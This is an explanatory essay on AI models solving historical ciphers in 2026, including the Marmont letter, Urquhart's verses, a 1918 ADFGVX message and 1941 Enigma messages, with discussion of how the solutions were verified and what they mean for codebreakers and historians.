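Bruton and colleagues worked on homophonic ciphers, the family to which Eugène's belongs, and their scores look impressive. They enciphered English and Swedish texts from 1500 to 1899 by computer. The English training set had 965,344 texts, each in four enciphered versions, some with deliberate transcription errors. The texts ranged from 50 to 1,000 characters.

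They then trained neural networks on the ciphertexts paired with the correct plaintexts. In tests on new texts, the average scores for each language, length and type of cipher ranged from 0.986 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Even 50 characters were enough for scores in this range, and the century a text came from made no real difference.

However, all the keys came from one large list, in which each number always meant the same letter. In the paper's English example, 0675 is T and 4770 is H. One key might leave out some of the numbers for T, but no key would use 0675 for anything else. A network trained on millions of examples could learn the list, and after that it was deciphering with a known key.

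The researchers acknowledge this, and they tested it. When they used keys from outside the list, the score fell to 0.08 or less. The network therefore could not have read a letter like Eugène's unless somebody already had the full table and had used it to make training examples. All the test texts were artificial, so the results don't show how well the network would handle a real clerk's habits.

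The failure is useful because a letter that comes out as gibberish probably doesn't belong to a known family of ciphers, while one that reads well does. A test like this might have saved the Nancy team a few months, because Charles V's secretaries reused nearly the same key for years, but somebody would have had to transcribe the letter first.

### Reading the Copiale cipher straight from images

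Two other papers in the 2026 proceedings described attempts to skip transcription. Both used the Copiale manuscript, a German text about the rituals of a secret society, written in a cipher of roughly 100 signs. Kevin Knight, Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer had deciphered it in 2011, so the researchers could match pictures of its lines with the correct German.

Kang and colleagues trained a handwriting-recognition model to turn a picture of a coded line into plaintext. They trained it first on 66,492 lines of ordinary handwriting, then on 1,269 lines of the Copiale cipher. On 370 lines not used in training, it got about 11 per cent of the characters and about a third of the words wrong. Without the training on ordinary handwriting, it got 46 per cent of the characters wrong.

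Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues compared this direct approach with the traditional one, in which one network transcribes the signs and another deciphers them. They had about 2,000 real lines and made 115,000 artificial ones by printing old German books in a Copiale font. Both approaches did well on the artificial lines but badly on the real ones.

| System | Character error on the real manuscript |
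|---|---|
| Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues, transcription then decipherment | 43.0% |
| Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues, direct | 39.3% |
| Kang and colleagues, direct, without extra handwriting practice | 46.1% |
| Kang and colleagues, direct, with extra handwriting practice | 11.0% |

The direct method did better in the first pair of results, which fits the idea that transcription mistakes carry over into the plaintext. Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues blame the poor scores on a shortage of real examples. They seem too pessimistic in treating their result as about the best that 2,000 lines allow, because Kang and colleagues did far better with fewer Copiale lines. The test lines were not identical, but that would hardly explain a difference between 39 and 11 per cent.

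Kang and colleagues think the practice material taught their model to recognize handwriting in general. It may also have taught the model some language, since nearly half of the practice lines came from a multilingual European collection that probably included German. This would fit the other team's finding that their software could identify the Copiale signs with 91 per cent accuracy and still produce bad German.

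Both systems learned the Copiale key from lines whose plaintext was already known. Neither recovered an unknown key, and each would need new training for a different cipher. This approach could save a lot of work on a long manuscript once scholars have read a few dozen pages, but with a single letter in an unknown cipher there would be nothing to train on.

Lasry's paper argues against dropping transcription. With an unfamiliar cipher, codebreakers often notice that they have misread a sign only when the decipherment goes wrong, and then have to find that sign on the page again. A system that goes straight from picture to plaintext produces no list of signs to correct.

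### One run instead of several stages

Astra's run on the Marmont letter went through much the same stages as the older work. Unusually, one general-purpose model handled both the transcription and the decipherment, and nobody had trained it for this cipher.

GPT-5.2 had already both transcribed and deciphered the postcard with numbers in alphabetical order, but the key to that cipher is easy to guess. The specialized programs could handle much harder ciphers, but each did only part of the job or needed a key that somebody already had.

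CrypTool 2 now has a chat assistant, which Kopal and two colleagues describe in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and can choose tools, connect them and find out why a setup isn't working. In their examples, which cover textbook ciphers and a simulated Enigma machine, the user types in the text, whereas Church started from a picture.

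His letter was easier than some of the others in one respect, because the clerk had apparently spelled out most of the names. The meaning of Wandersleben's "164" is still unknown.

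## Which other old ciphers were read with AI in 2026?

The Marmont letter is one of dozens of old ciphers that people solved with general-purpose AI models in 2026, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times. Three of the best documented are a verse by a seventeenth-century Scottish writer, a German radio message from 1918 and a German Enigma message from 1941. Each used a different kind of cipher, and none resembled Eugène's.

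### The Cyphral Distich

The Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart published his book *Logopandecteision* in 1653. The 1834 edition ends with "The Cyphral Distich", two lines of 32 numbers each (a distich is a two-line verse). *Notes and Queries* printed it as an open problem in 1899, and Klaus Schmeh included it in *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017).

Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, announced on 31 August in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026) that Anthropic's model had found the answer. The key is the text of 32 short appeals, which Urquhart calls Proquiritations, printed just before the numbers in the book. The first number is 5, so the reader takes the first letter of the fifth word of the first appeal, which is O. The second number is 3, and the third word of the second appeal gives G. After 32 appeals the reader has "O God uphold King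 Charls the Second and". The second line of numbers, applied to the same appeals, gives "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

This explains why counting how often each number occurs had not helped anyone read the cipher. In the first line, 5 occurs three times and stands for O, N and S. Schmeh had guessed in *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* (2019) that Urquhart's ciphers might be nomenclators, with low numbers for letters and high ones for words. The guess was reasonable because low numbers are by far the most common, but the reason seems to be that Urquhart usually took the first suitable word he came to.

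Fable 5.1 solved the Distich in 44 minutes, without any messages from Jaff during that time. But he had spent months trying to get AI models to solve an important old cipher, and none of the others had produced a solution he could verify. Beforehand, he asked Fable 5.1 to avoid the most famous ciphers and those with many plausible answers. He also told it to read about the mathematical problems it had solved, because a cipher should be easy by comparison. The model looked at several ciphers before choosing this one. Jaff writes that it finished "within a day", so the 44 minutes probably don't include that search.

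He thinks other leading models could have broken the code, and calls the solution "quite embarrassing for humans in hindsight". The poem printed with the numbers promises the reader "his own heart's wishes", and the appeals repeatedly end with phrases such as "is the desire" or "wish". Urquhart also draws attention to the number 32.

### The dispute over the Distich

Bruce Schneier wrote about the solution on 9 September, and readers questioned it in the comments on Schneier on Security (2026). The first comment linked to a file from Reticuli Labs whose name included "refutation" and the date 1 September. Another reader quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage saying that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book has no numbers after the last appeal, only ornaments, some Latin and a closing statement. Jaff had worked from the 1834 edition, so somebody might have added the numbers in the 181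 years between the two. A third reader suggested that pirated copies might contain "dodgy additions".

The commenter kjfriedo replied on 10 September that the British Library copy does lack the Distich, but that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland has it, and gave the shelfmark. kjfriedo had also found that Jaff's rule works with the appeals in the order of the 1834 edition.

These are mostly anonymous blog comments, so they are better treated as leads than as findings. David Oranchak, who helped to solve the Zodiac Killer's 340-character message, is a better authority. On 7 November he wrote in the same comments on Schneier on Security that he had made a video going through the steps of checking Urquhart's two ciphers, and that the solutions "do appear to be correct". However, he could trace the Distich back only to 1834, and asked for help finding an earlier copy. A photograph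 of the page in the Scottish copy would meet that request.

The missing page has little bearing on whether the rule is right. The rule turns the numbers into two lines of 32 letters that rhyme and make sense, no matter who wrote the numbers. Unlike a homophonic cipher, it has no table of values that a solver could adjust to improve the result. Jaff mentions one inexact count, which works only if the Latin phrase *hinc inde* is treated as one word, but this affects only a single letter.

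The missing page matters more for whether Urquhart wrote the verse. Copies of the same seventeenth-century edition often differ, because printers changed pages during the run and loose leaves got lost. The page's absence from one copy is therefore weak evidence against his authorship. His other cipher is stronger evidence that he wrote the verse.

### Urquhart's longer cipher

The Cyphral Octastich, in Urquhart's *The Jewel* of 1652, has 285 numbers. Fable 5.1 found that it works nearly the same way, but its numbers refer to successive pages of the book instead of successive appeals. The plaintext is an eight-line prayer for Charles II, followed by "Amen, so be it". Urquhart was writing in London under a republic that had beheaded Charles's father, so he had good reason to hide the prayer.

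The rule fits less well here. Of the 275 letters that the model could check, 231 come from the first word on the page that begins with the right letter. This is good evidence, because a reader who knows the plaintext can predict most of Urquhart's numbers without looking at them. The other 44 are one to three words off. The model's explanation is that the digital text it used contained hyphens, ampersands and an untranscribed Greek phrase. This is plausible, but a solver who may move three words in either direction can choose from up to seven letters, so these 44 are much weaker evidence than the 231.

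There are two larger problems. Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, which isn't English. Every number from the 159th onwards refers to the page before the one it should, as if Urquhart had used one page twice or the printer had repeated a number.

According to kjfriedo, research scans of a copy of *The Jewel* in Glasgow show that the leaves with the Octastich are an original part of the book. If so, Urquhart was using this type of cipher in print by 1652, and a nineteenth-century editor is unlikely to have invented a matching one for the Distich. The scans also give the same nine unreadable letters, so errors in the digital text did not cause them. The page numbers have no gaps or repeats in the relevant places, so something else must explain the shift at the 159th number. The letters after the shift do begin the word THIS, as stated in the model's output, although the first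 letter depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines. By kjfriedo's account, a check of all 285 numbers against the scans was still to come.

One anonymous reader proposed that "Conerth" was a family name, a variant of "Cornerth". That seems unlikely. The last two letters may be the word "to", which fits the next words, "this usurp'd authoritie", and the other seven could be a garbled "contrary" or a similar word.

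### The German radio message of 1918

On 17 September a developer who writes as Prinz published a solution to a German army message from the weeks after the armistice. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) explains that the Germans used a cipher called ADFGVX, after the only six letters in its messages. The clerk used a grid to replace every letter with a pair of these six. With the keyword HOUSE for the grid, for example, R becomes GD and N becomes FV. He then wrote the pairs in rows under a keyword and copied them out column by column, which separated the two halves of most pairs.

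People had already read hundreds of these messages, many with keywords that are now in print, but more than a dozen remained unread. GPT-6 Astra read one of them with TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"), a keyword from J. Rives Childs's history of German military ciphers. According to the message, an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol, in the Crimea, and an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th.

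Astra suggested a reason why nobody had read it. According to Childs, the Germans introduced this keyword on 9 December 1918, but Prinz dates the message to 27 November. Anyone who tried only the keywords in force on that date would have missed it. The solution was therefore closer to finding the right one among known keywords than to recovering an unknown one. A computer can quickly try every published keyword on every unread message, so it would be a little surprising if no specialist had done it. Prinz claims only that nobody had read the message before "to my knowledge".

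The reading is secure because the 85 letters form good German with two obvious slips, EINLIEG for *einlief* ("put in") and S4 for the date of the cruiser's arrival. Astra also found outside evidence in the log of HMS Canterbury. The ship reached Sevastopol on 24 November, and the log records an Allied squadron arriving on the 26th. These dates supply the missing digit and confirm the rest of the message.

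The date of sending is less certain. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) gives 29 November, but Prinz, who cites the page on which the message appears, is more likely to be right. The squadron had already arrived by either date, so the sender's use of "follows" is odd. Perhaps he was passing on a report a few days old.

Prinz doesn't say how long the run took or what he told the model, so it is harder than in the other cases to tell how much Astra did without help.

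### The Enigma message of 10 July 1941

Enigma was the German forces' cipher machine. Its wheels turned as the operator typed, so the substitution changed with every letter. Codebreakers in Britain read much of its traffic during the Second World War, but a few messages are still unread, and the website Crypto Cellar Research publishes them for anyone to try. One was an 82-letter message to the supply staff of the SS Totenkopf division, which people had tried and failed to read since 2005.

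Carter Leffen, whose post on this message later led Church to the Marmont letter, asked GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break anything on the site. (The site's account spells his name Leffer.) On 15 September he sent the result to Frode Weierud, who runs the site. Weierud (2026) writes in *The MVUEH Break* that it was immediately clear that the key and plaintext were correct.

Astra itself chose the message. It suspected that the text was related to that of the next message in the log, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. After trying several other approaches, it guessed that the place name "Rosenow Rosenow" occurred in both, the kind of guess codebreakers call a crib. Astra then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for settings consistent with a crib, and the search found the key.

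The two messages were almost the same. The sender of the shorter one had misspelt *Bitte* ("please") and signed his name, Waschbusch, once instead of twice. Somebody else had deciphered one of the messages nine years earlier, so it is a very strong check on the new decipherment. Because the messages are so similar, historians learned almost nothing new about the SS from the newly deciphered one.

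Weierud lists several likely reasons for the earlier failures. The transcription contained errors, one of the machine's wheels made a rare extra turn near the end of the message, and the settings differed completely from those of the other messages sent that day. *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) had noted in July that the message probably used a different key, so Astra may have found this hint on the site.

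Accounts differ on how long the decipherment took. Weierud mentions two days and thinks a person would have needed weeks or months. At the end of November, Sciortino (2026) reported in *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* that it took ten hours and that the user was a Bloomberg employee with no experience. Both figures could be right if the model worked for ten hours over two days.

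The main puzzle is what Astra did in the archives. In its logs, Astra cited two files of radio messages in the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive. The references are correct, but Weierud had not given them on his site, where he wrote only that such collections existed. Schneier (2026) called the break "pretty amazing" in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, and Weierud commented there that only Leffen had all the logs. Weierud wondered whether Astra had registered with the archive as a researcher, but doubted that the files had mattered to the solution. One log entry supports his doubt, because Astra reported in it that it had looked at catalogue entries but could not see the scans.

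On 20 September a user broke a second message from the site with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The message is dated 31 July 1941 and is 63 letters long. This time the crib was the signature of an officer named Hartjenstein, which is common in these messages. Kurfürst (2026), in *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války*, reports that Claude received more human hints than Astra did. Weierud accepts this solution too, but less is publicly known about how the user and the model reached it.

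| Text | Model and user | Time | Human help | Best check | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distich, 1653 | Claude Fable 5.1, Jaff | 44 minutes | Advice on which cipher to choose | Oranchak's verification | Which early copies contain it |
| Octastich, 1652 | Claude Fable 5.1, Jaff | Not given | Same as for the Distich | Part of the Glasgow copy | Nine unreadable letters |
| Radio message, 1918 | GPT-6 Astra, Prinz | Not given | Not described | A British ship's log | Whether anyone had read it before |
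| Enigma, 10 July 1941 | GPT-6 Astra, Leffen | Ten hours or two days | Directed to the website | A nearly identical message | How it found the archive files |
| Enigma, 31 July 1941 | Claude Opus 5, user not named | Not given | More hints than Astra had | Weierud's acceptance | Few published details |

### Breen's trials

The historian Benjamin Breen tried the new models on a wider range of problems in September, including seventeenth-century letters he wanted to decode. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) suggests that AI does best when experts have already identified a problem, the evidence is online, and someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. He puts codebreaking first among the kinds of historical work that meet these conditions.

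Breen thinks the breakthrough with the 1941 message came from noticing all the available information rather than from codebreaking, and he stresses the note about the Bundesarchiv. Weierud's doubts about those files count against that detail. But Breen has a point about the related message, because the crib came from a text that had been public for years.

One of his own trials, which did not involve a cipher, used a passage that Isaac Newton had translated into Latin from a French alchemical work. GPT-6 Astra identified the original, apparently for the first time. A reader can check this kind of answer by comparing the two texts.

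He also gave Astra *Liber Loagaeth*, a book in an "angelic" language that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee took down from his assistant Edward Kelley. Astra concluded that the book was not in code and that nearly all of it was nonsense syllables. After comparing the repetitions in the text with Dee's diary, it also concluded that Kelley had grown lazier after a certain date and begun to repeat himself. Breen finds this convincing, since he already thought Kelley a charlatan. Astra's reading is probably right, but it doesn't meet Breen's own last condition very well, because there is no key to confirm it and failing to find one doesn't prove that the text isn't in cipher.

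### What is left on Tomokiyo's list

Early in 2026, Satoshi Tomokiyo had little reason to expect AI to read old ciphers. In February he tried an AI on a puzzle from a Japanese television series, in which the solver factors a 36-digit number into primes and turns the exponents into letters that spell ENIGMA. The AI failed at what he called a "simple task", according to Cryptiana (2026). In April, Cryptiana still listed three ciphers from Charles V's correspondence as unsolved, and Tomokiyo asked readers whether any of the Emperor's known ciphers matched them.

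By 16 October he had told AFP that most of the ciphers on his list had been solved with AI since mid-September. AFP doesn't give the number solved or say how many of the solutions he had checked himself, as he did with Church's.

He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years, because an AI has less relevant material to work with. The solved cases support this. Fable 5.1 had the text of Urquhart's books, and Astra had a published keyword for one message and a near-copy of the other. For the Marmont letter, it had Daniel Tant's partial key. Without such material, a cipher has to be solved from its own text, and many are too short for that.

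AFP doesn't name the ciphers that remain unsolved, but Tomokiyo's earlier posts describe some good candidates. In October 2025 he added a 1657 letter from the French minister Le Tellier to a general in Flanders. It has only about 200 cipher signs, less than a sixth as many as Eugène's, and he thought it might be "a bit too short". Another candidate is an 1808 letter from the American diplomat John Armstrong to James Madison. Scholars can read many of Armstrong's letters with a key they reconstructed from decoded ones, but he wrote this one in another code. A model may have solved either letter since then, although more computing power alone would not have supplied the missing evidence.

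Mistakes by the writer are another obstacle. No one has deciphered the last part of Kryptos, a sculpture at the CIA's headquarters, since 1990, even though it has only 97 characters and its creator, Jim Sanborn, has published several hints. Tomokiyo suspects that errors in the encryption make it an unfair puzzle. It was also one of the ciphers that Jaff told Fable 5.1 to leave alone. By 2025 Sanborn had received tens of thousands of proposed solutions, including many meaningless ones that people had generated with AI, and had started charging $50 to look at them.

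### Old ciphers and modern encryption

TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn’t discovered* paired the Marmont letter with a report on Claude testing elliptic-curve encryption, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. The two have little in common. A clerk's cipher leaves traces of his language in the encrypted text. Modern systems are meant to leave none, even when an attacker knows exactly how the system works and has a great deal of encrypted text. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve without the secret key, and knowing French or military history doesn't help. These differences don't make modern encryption safe from AI. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on having Claude look for cryptographic weaknesses, and it found some. But that is mathematical research on particular systems,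 and its results are better evidence of how safe those systems are than the decipherment of the Marmont letter.

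## What do codebreakers and historians think of it?

Satoshi Tomokiyo told AFP, for its report of 16 October, that he had "mixed feelings" about AI. He was "excited long-time problems are now solved", but AI seemed to have solved them "so easily". Newspaper headlines that month, including one in The Straits Times, attributed his phrase to codebreakers as a group.

Tomokiyo told AFP that a fellow codebreaker, whom AFP doesn't name, had said to him, "I feel useless." The regret in AFP's report therefore comes from two people, one of them anonymous and quoted secondhand. The Straits Times put an AI-generated summary above the article that attributed Tomokiyo's comments to "some" codebreakers. The summary also said that amateurs and professionals call AI a "turning point", a phrase Tomokiyo used on his website.

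Others may still share his view. Solvers send him their results and questions, and they had seen most of his list disappear in about a month.

### Other codebreakers

Klaus Schmeh seems more pleased than sorry that AI helped solve five coded messages he had spent years on. Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent them to Nazi intelligence in February 1944. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) reports that Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old Turkish cybersecurity researcher, read all five in September 2026 with the help of AI models, including GPT-6 Astra. Schmeh announced the solution on his blog as "another Top 50 crypto mystery solved", referring to his own list of the top 50 unsolved messages. A few weeks later a Russian engineer used AI to read a message from a bottle buried near Kaliningrad, and Schmeh described that solution on his blog too.

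Frode Weierud, who runs the website with the unread Enigma messages, says in a passage that Schneier quotes that the "most astonishing thing" about the breaking of the July 1941 message is that Astra did it entirely on its own. He and his colleagues are still going through Astra's logs to find out how.

Bruce Schneier has commented only briefly. In September he wrote that AI is good at things that involve "lots of searching and testing". In *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI*, Schneier (2026) gives the letter to Marmont a single line and mistakenly calls Eugène Napoleon's nephew instead of his stepson.

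AFP does not quote George Lasry or Nils Kopal, two of the best-known specialists in deciphering old letters by computer, or Elonka Dunin, an American writer on unsolved codes. Lasry and Kopal both published papers on software for historical ciphers in June, before OpenAI released Astra, so those papers can't be reactions to it.

### The pleasure of solving it first

Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana, illustrates what a hobbyist stands to lose. In October 2025 he returned to a Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552 that he had failed to solve five years earlier. He had the ciphertext and a decipherment from the period, but couldn't tell which signs went with which letters. He noticed that two pairs of repeated signs seemed to match "ta ta" and "sa sa" in the Italian, and worked outwards from there. He took one sign to mean "in" until near the end, when he found that it meant "no".

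He remarked afterwards that such a step doesn't seem so difficult "once the deed is achieved". That partly answers his own worry about AI, because old problems tend to look easy once solved, whoever solved them. By Church's own account, the letter to Marmont also needed more labour than brilliance, and a commenter on Schneier's post called it "just a time problem". Its quick solution casts less doubt on codebreakers' talent than the solution of the Enigma message, which people had tried and failed to read.

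The concern about lost satisfaction is harder to answer. Chess players have lived with stronger machines since the 1990s and still enjoy the game, and codebreakers can still enjoy setting each other puzzles. Tomokiyo set one in February 2026, a message in a cipher that uses a long passage of text as its key. He had heard that such ciphers were solvable but wasn't convinced. Matthew Brown, who helped solve William Perwich's letter of 1670, replied within a week. He had used a computer to look for long words, extended the fragments by hand, and recovered far more than the 20 consecutive words Tomokiyo had asked for.

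But deciphering a letter from 1809 differs from playing chess, because only one person can be the first to recover its text. Hobbyists can still try Eugène's cipher without looking at Church's solution. It would be good practice, though it would add nothing to what anyone knows about 1809.

Historians don't share this loss, because they mostly want the text and care much less how somebody got it. The recent history of Kryptos, the sculpture at the CIA, shows the difference. In September 2025 the writers Jaret Kobek and Richard Byrne were looking for hints to its unsolved last part among Jim Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian, and found the plaintext. Sanborn went ahead with a planned auction of the secret because the method of encryption was still unknown. Cryptiana reports that an anonymous bidder paid $963,000 in November for the secret and his archive. Puzzle enthusiasts evidently don't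 count finding the plaintext as solving the puzzle, but a historian would prefer such a find to any decipherment, because an author's own plaintext is better evidence.

### Unread archives and new people to read them

People who welcome the change can point to the coded letters in archives that nobody has read. Historians such as Angela Kreider, who edits James Madison's papers at the University of Virginia, do ask for help with them. In 2025 she turned to codebreakers over the 1808 letter from John Armstrong, which nobody could read. Church's point that historians have little time for such ciphers applies to her too, as an editor with a volume to finish, and she would presumably be glad of a correct reading from a person or a model.

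AI has also opened codebreaking to people who had never worked on old ciphers, a point AFP emphasizes. These non-specialists do have technical backgrounds, though. Church is an AI engineer, Bozbulut works in cybersecurity, and Prinz, who published the German radio message of 1918, is a developer. They may have known little about codebreaking, but they knew what to ask a model and could probably follow the programs it wrote. A local historian with a coded letter and no such experience might get less out of the same model and find it harder to tell when the answer was wrong.

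Easier access also brings more wrong answers. People sent Sanborn thousands of meaningless AI-generated solutions, and most had no way to test them. Church could test his solution, and he still took it to Tomokiyo.

### Is a codebreaker's skill still needed?

Models have already chosen some of the problems to work on, as with the Enigma message and Urquhart's distich, but both times they chose from problems that people had collected. Tomokiyo's entry for Le Tellier's letter of 1657, for example, began with a tip from a correspondent, Alexandre Pillon, and Tomokiyo transcribed the signs himself. Church calls Cryptiana "the product of decades of one man's careful work", and without it he would probably never have heard of the letter to Marmont.

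The Koehler messages show how much a decipherment can depend on finding the right document, even with capable software. According to Netzwoche, Bozbulut found a message in the US Coast Guard's archives that resembled one of the five. By comparing the two with the models' help, he worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book.

A model can also do part of the checking, by repeating a search or transcribing a page again. It is less useful when the doubt concerns a physical object, such as the printed copies in the dispute over Urquhart's ciphers. A commenter on Schneier on Security concluded that such work still needs "copy-specific provenance and reproducibility", meaning that a solver should say which surviving copy the text comes from and other people should be able to repeat the result. This checking takes patience and some knowledge of old books, but no particular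 talent for breaking ciphers.

Interpretation is even further from codebreaking. Daniel Larsen, a historian at the University of Glasgow, argues in *Proceedings of Histocrypt 2026* (2026) that the history of codes offers insight into "cultures of secrecy" in government. His example is American diplomacy in the First World War. The British had solved the US codebooks by late 1915, and a historian can ask how officials came to trust such weak codes and what they thought needed hiding.

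Tomokiyo collects stories of this sort too. One concerns Alexander von Greiffenklau, the Holy Roman Emperor's representative in Constantinople, who in 1646 resisted a new cipher from Vienna. He complained that changing over would cause him "irreparable confusion and hindrance", and warned that he might have to write openly or leave sensitive things out. Readers can learn more about how diplomats used ciphers from this complaint than from the average decoded letter. A historian had to read the correspondence about the cipher, as well as the messages written in it, to find the story.

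The codebreaker who felt useless is therefore right about finding the key, which is probably the stage of the work that hobbyists enjoy most. For many ciphers, searching for a key by hand or writing one's own solver now looks unnecessary. People who also know a period's archives and handwriting still have plenty to do, though they may reasonably feel that it is a different hobby.

### Breen's proposal

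Live Science reported on 2 October that the announcement of Church's result had historians excited that AI might become a modern "Rosetta Stone" for coded messages. The comparison is loose. The Rosetta Stone was useful because it carried the same decree in Greek, which scholars could read, and in two Egyptian scripts. In the Marmont case, Tant's partial key and Napoleon's printed order served a purpose closer to the Stone's, and the AI's role was more like that of the scholars who studied it.

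Among historians, Benjamin Breen has made the most developed case for enthusiasm, though he published it on 24 September, six days before Church's announcement. Breen wants AI companies, historians and funding bodies to start working together, with groups of historians using the newest models on open problems. He expects this to produce many advances, some of them important, and says he couldn't have said so even a year earlier.

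He doesn't expect the models to do equally well on every problem. He sets out five conditions for a suitable one, and the letter to Marmont meets them almost perfectly. The table compares reading the letter with determining whether it influenced Marmont's march north.

| Breen's condition | Reading the letter | Whether it influenced Marmont |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have already identified the problem | Yes, it was on Tomokiyo's list | Hardly |
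| The evidence is digitized and accessible | Yes, the plate and Tant's table | Unclear, and some may be lost |
| It suits the models' strengths, such as languages, mathematics and long searches | Yes | Partly, if there are papers to search |
| Purpose-built software would help | Yes, a solver | Not much |
| Somebody can clearly prove or disprove the answer | Yes, for nearly all of the text | Only if a revealing document turns up |

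Most historical debates look more like the right-hand column. Historians disagree about causes and motives, and a new document usually shifts the argument without ending it. Breen knows this, and he thinks the last condition is a key reason AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and not in the humanities.

But it makes one of his other hopes harder to share. Besides codebreaking and tracing texts through translations, he wants models to connect findings that specialists have published in separate small fields, and he thinks this might matter most. He may be right, but a suggested link between, say, a study of Dalmatian trade and one of French military pay would rarely have a test as clear as applying a key to a ciphertext. Historians would have to argue over it as usual, and a model that produced hundreds of plausible links could give them a lot of extra work.

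The condition about digitized evidence also has a drawback, because it favours archives that could afford to photograph their holdings. A research programme built on it would tend towards questions that can be answered from those holdings. Funding might help if some of it went on scanning.

Breen also concedes that models search for evidence in ways that experts find hard to trace. He is referring to the German archive files that Astra cited during the Enigma break, whose origin still puzzles Weierud. This is only a curiosity for a codebreaker, because a readable message shows that the solution is right, but a historian has to say where evidence came from and can't reasonably cite a file that the model may not have seen.

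According to the University of Oslo, Michelle Waldispühl's team has already brought historians and computer scientists together in this way. Breen adds the AI companies, with their newest models and their money. These companies might well prefer problems that make good headlines, and a letter ordered by Napoleon is easier to publicize than a thousand pages of parish accounts.

### From one letter to ten million pages

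AFP also describes three much larger projects in which AI helps historians read unencrypted documents. The largest is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts to build a searchable collection on Jewish history and culture. "No human being could process such a quantity," its leader, Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra of the École Pratique des Hautes Études in Paris, told AFP. At ten minutes a page, which would be quick for a medieval manuscript, one person would need about 1.7 million hours, or more than 900 working years.

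The second project, e-NDP, concerns the medieval archives of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. Its team trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of notaries' heavily abbreviated Latin minutes. The historian Julie Claustre, who leads the project, estimates that the same work would take several decades by hand. Thirty years would mean about two pages a working day, a slow but believable pace for transcribing and checking difficult handwriting.

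The notaries weren't hiding anything, though AFP calls this task "not dissimilar to code-breaking" and it must feel that way to a beginner. A clerk who wrote *dns* with a stroke above it for *dominus* ("lord") expected any colleague to understand him, and modern scholars know the convention from thousands of other documents. They can therefore give a program some pages with the correct readings, and it learns from these to read the rest. Church had no such pages for Eugène's cipher. Even with a perfect transcription of its 24 rows, the AI would still have had to find out what most of the signs meant.

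Mistakes are also harder to spot in a cipher than in Latin. The Notre-Dame system recognizes between 88 and 94 per cent of characters correctly. If its mistakes fell at random, between 46 and 69 per cent of six-letter words would have no errors. The real figure should be higher, because mistakes probably cluster on the worst pages. A historian who knows Latin can often work out a damaged word, and a search program can allow for a wrong letter or two. At the same error rates, between 78 and 156 of the 1,300 signs in Eugène's letter would be misread, and nobody could have told which ones until the cipher was partly solved.

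The Herculaneum scrolls present a third kind of problem, because nobody can see the writing. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonized hundreds of papyrus rolls, leaving them too fragile to open. Researchers X-ray them and use AI to help reveal the ink. In June 2026 a team in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, a treatise on ethics. The text is more than a metre long and includes discussion of Stoic philosophy, according to RIMPA (2026), an association for records managers. Once the letters are visible, a scholar who knows the ancient language can read them without a key.

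A single treatise can still matter a good deal, since so much ancient philosophy has disappeared. With the Hebrew manuscripts and the cathedral's minutes, the gain comes mainly from quantity. A notary's entry about an abandoned child records one case, but historians can use a searchable run of entries to see how often children were abandoned, who paid for their care and whether the arrangements changed. The Notre-Dame project has already produced information on this, and on the cathedral's building work and staff. Stoekl Ben Ezra hopes for something similar from his "huge Facebook of the past", in which researchers could follow links between people, places and ideas across manuscripts that no one scholar would read together.

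Claustre told AFP that automation is "not just a time-saver", because it permits inquiries that weren't possible before. This is a stronger argument for AI than the speed of Church's six-hour run, and it could also apply to ciphers. One decoded letter from Eugène adds little to the history of 1809. If historians could easily read every coded letter Napoleon's commanders sent that year, they could compare what the generals put in cipher with what they left in plain French, and see whether men like Marmont received the same encouraging figures as everyone else.
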